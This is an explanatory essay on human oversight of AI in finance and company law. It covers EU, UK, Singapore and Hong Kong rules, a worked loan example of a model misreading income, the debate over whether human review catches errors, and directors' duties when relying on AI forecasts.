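EU data protection law gives people the right to contest a decision that significantly affects them if a machine made it alone. In 2023 the EU's top court considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. It held that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee confirm whatever the score implies. Few legal rules depend on how much people defer to a machine instead of whether a person was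 present.

### ESMA, the UK, Singapore and Hong Kong

In a May 2024 statement, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) confirmed that investment firms' usual duties apply when they use AI to support advice. The duties also apply when staff use tools such as ChatGPT, with or without senior management's knowledge, so a firm can't excuse bad advice on the grounds that the adviser wasn't allowed to use a chatbot.

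The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has relied on existing rules instead of writing separate ones for AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime makes named executives accountable for their areas. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for taking a "wait and see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what level of assurance senior managers should have about AI systems. The criticism has some force, because an executive who must take "reasonable steps" to prevent harm may not know whether that means checking every AI recommendation or one in 50.

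The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 for all the financial institutions it supervises. The guidelines would cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Rating reliance separately is a good idea because it would draw attention to a drafting tool that is simple but whose drafts nobody changes.

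Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission has been more specific. In a November 2024 circular on generative AI language models, it classed investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. Under the circular, firms should have a person check the facts in the output before it reaches the user, tell clients that they are dealing with AI, and test whether the output holds up when the prompt is reworded. The audits support that test, since even reordering the options changed some of ChatGPT's strategic advice.

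### One loan application

Regulators recommend similar enough controls that one invented loan decision can illustrate them. A self-employed electrician applies to an Irish lender for €20,000. A language model reads her bank statements and writes that she has a "stable annual income of €61,000", but €18,000 of that was an insurance payout for a stolen van. The lender refuses applications if total loan repayments would exceed 40% of income.

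| | Model's summary | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | €61,000 | €43,000 |
| Annual repayments, including the new loan | €19,200 | €19,200 |
| Repayments as a share of income | 31% | 45% |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

The inventory of uses comes first, and it lists the tool's purpose as extracting figures from documents. If a software update has since made the tool recommend decisions too, comparing the entry with the tool's current use would reveal the change and should trigger a new assessment. Checking the inventory can't reveal that the €61,000 figure is wrong.

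Testing before release could reveal this kind of mistake. If the model makes it in 1% of files, a test on 100 random files has a 37% chance of finding no examples (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 files, the chance falls to about 5%. The lender could do better by deliberately including applicants with insurance payouts, gifts and sales of equipment, because a random sample contains few of them.

Lenders can also set review requirements based on the stakes. This lender requires a second underwriter for loans above €25,000, so this loan gets only one review. Although loan size is a reasonable measure of how much the lender could lose, it is a poor guide to whether the model is wrong. A better rule might require full review if a 25% lower income would change the decision. In this case, income would fall to €45,750 and repayments would take 42% of it, which would change the decision and send the file for full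 review.

A reviewer who sees only the summary will almost certainly miss the error, because the arithmetic is correct and the text is consistent. Opening the bank statements would give the reviewer a good chance of noticing the insurer's name beside an €18,000 deposit. The lender could also have the reviewer write down an income figure before seeing the model's, although the evidence on whether deciding first helps is mixed.

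Records help only after the loan is made. If the electrician falls behind on her repayments, a log of the model's output and the reviewer's changes would show where the €61,000 came from. The lender could then search for other applicants whose insurance payouts the model had counted as income. If the lender kept only the final decision, it couldn't tell whether the reviewer had copied the figure from the model or worked it out.

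If three underwriters notice the same mistake, someone needs the authority to suspend the tool, and the underwriters need to know who that is. Naming a responsible person serves this purpose, although it doesn't directly catch mistakes.

All these controls work less well when the model wrongly recommends a refusal. The lender never learns that a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it can have a low default rate while turning away good customers. It could look for these errors by having underwriters assess a random sample of refusals without seeing the model's recommendation. The applicant may also catch the mistake if the lender tells her the real reason for the refusal and lets her contest it.

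### Whether human review catches errors or shifts blame

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued against relying on human review in a 2022 article on government algorithms. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect, such as reliably spotting a system's mistakes. The policies also make it easier to adopt a faulty system, because its buyers and developers can point to a person who is supposed to be in control, and that person gets the blame when something goes wrong.

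This could happen at the lender. An underwriter who signs off 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each if they take no breaks. That is enough time to read the model's summary but not a year of bank statements. If the electrician defaults, the file will contain the underwriter's signature but no record of the manager's decision to set the target at 60.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal before it went ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies his argument to the AI Act and concludes that policy has to account for people's tendency to take shortcuts. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*,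 Johannes Walter of the ZEW research institute warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

Green's proposal only partly applies to finance, because the public doesn't vote on a private bank's software, although a banking supervisor could demand the same evidence. Its burden of proof still applies. A bank that relies on reviewers to make a tool safe should be able to state what share of the tool's errors they catch, which it could measure by planting errors in the tool's output.

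The main reply to Green is that review often fails because firms set it up badly, and that it can work if reviewers have time, independent information and the power to refuse. The Federal Reserve's definition of effective challenge covers expertise, independence and standing, but not time, and it applies to people who examine the model itself over weeks or months. An underwriter with a queue of files has a different job, so a bank can't assume that good model validation makes up for rushed file reviews, or that careful file reviews make up for poor validation.

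Some evidence supports the reply. In the BCG experiment, 84.5% of consultants without AI found the right brand by reading the material themselves, so the material contained enough information to catch GPT-4's mistake. Consultants who challenged GPT-4 in conversation mostly got more arguments for its first answer. But no study described so far has varied reviewers' time, information and authority separately in a real firm, so the reply is plausible but largely untested. Green could also object that firms buy AI to save time, and that a review thorough enough to work may take as long as doing the job without the model.

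Reviewing fewer files more carefully may help reviewers catch more of the model's errors. Suppose the lender handles 10,000 files a year and the model is wrong on 200. Spending eight minutes on every file takes 80,000 minutes, and if reviewers catch 20% of the errors, they find 40. In the same time, they could spend 40 minutes on each of 2,000 files. If those files contain 120 of the errors and the longer review catches 70% of them, reviewers find 84.

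That only works if the lender can pick the right files. A random 2,000 would contain about 40 errors, and reviewers would find 28, fewer than when they reviewed every file. At these rates, the selected fifth must contain at least 29% of the errors to beat reviewing everything. The other 8,000 files would also go through without human review, which would violate a rule requiring a person to approve every output. Requiring a signature for each file may therefore lead to fewer corrected errors than reviewing a well-chosen fifth.

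### When a board relies on AI

Directors can use AI, but they can't hand over their responsibility to it. UK company law requires each director to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. The standard of care depends on what someone in that role should know, and rises if the director has special expertise. A former banker on the board is expected to ask harder questions about a financial forecast than a director without that background.

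Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers and employees, or on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The statute calls such an expert a "person", so a director who consults a chatbot alone may not be protected. A forecast from the finance director probably qualifies even if a model helped to produce it, provided the board has no reason to doubt it. It therefore matters whether somebody at the company has adopted the £4.2 million figure as their own and can explain it.

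In two older cases, courts faulted directors for relying on others without making their own checks. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent in approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and hadn't asked how he arrived at the price. In 2011 an Australian court found that directors of the property group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the outside auditor had also missed the error, but the court held that directors must read the accounts and apply their own minds to them.

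Neither case involved AI, but in both, several people had already handled a figure that was presented with confidence. A board could avoid the same mistake by requiring its papers to identify the important numbers that came from a model, give a range for each, and name the person who checked them and what they checked them against. The minutes could then record what the directors asked. If the finance director can defend a forecast only by pointing to the chatbot's confident wording, the board should send it back.

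These duties protect better against overreliance on AI than against underreliance. Courts generally look at how directors reached a decision and are reluctant to second-guess the result, so a board that carefully discusses good AI advice and then rejects it faces little legal risk, and less than a board that follows bad advice without discussion. Cautious directors may therefore ignore a forecast that has been more accurate than their own, and any resulting losses to shareholders are unlikely to be litigated.
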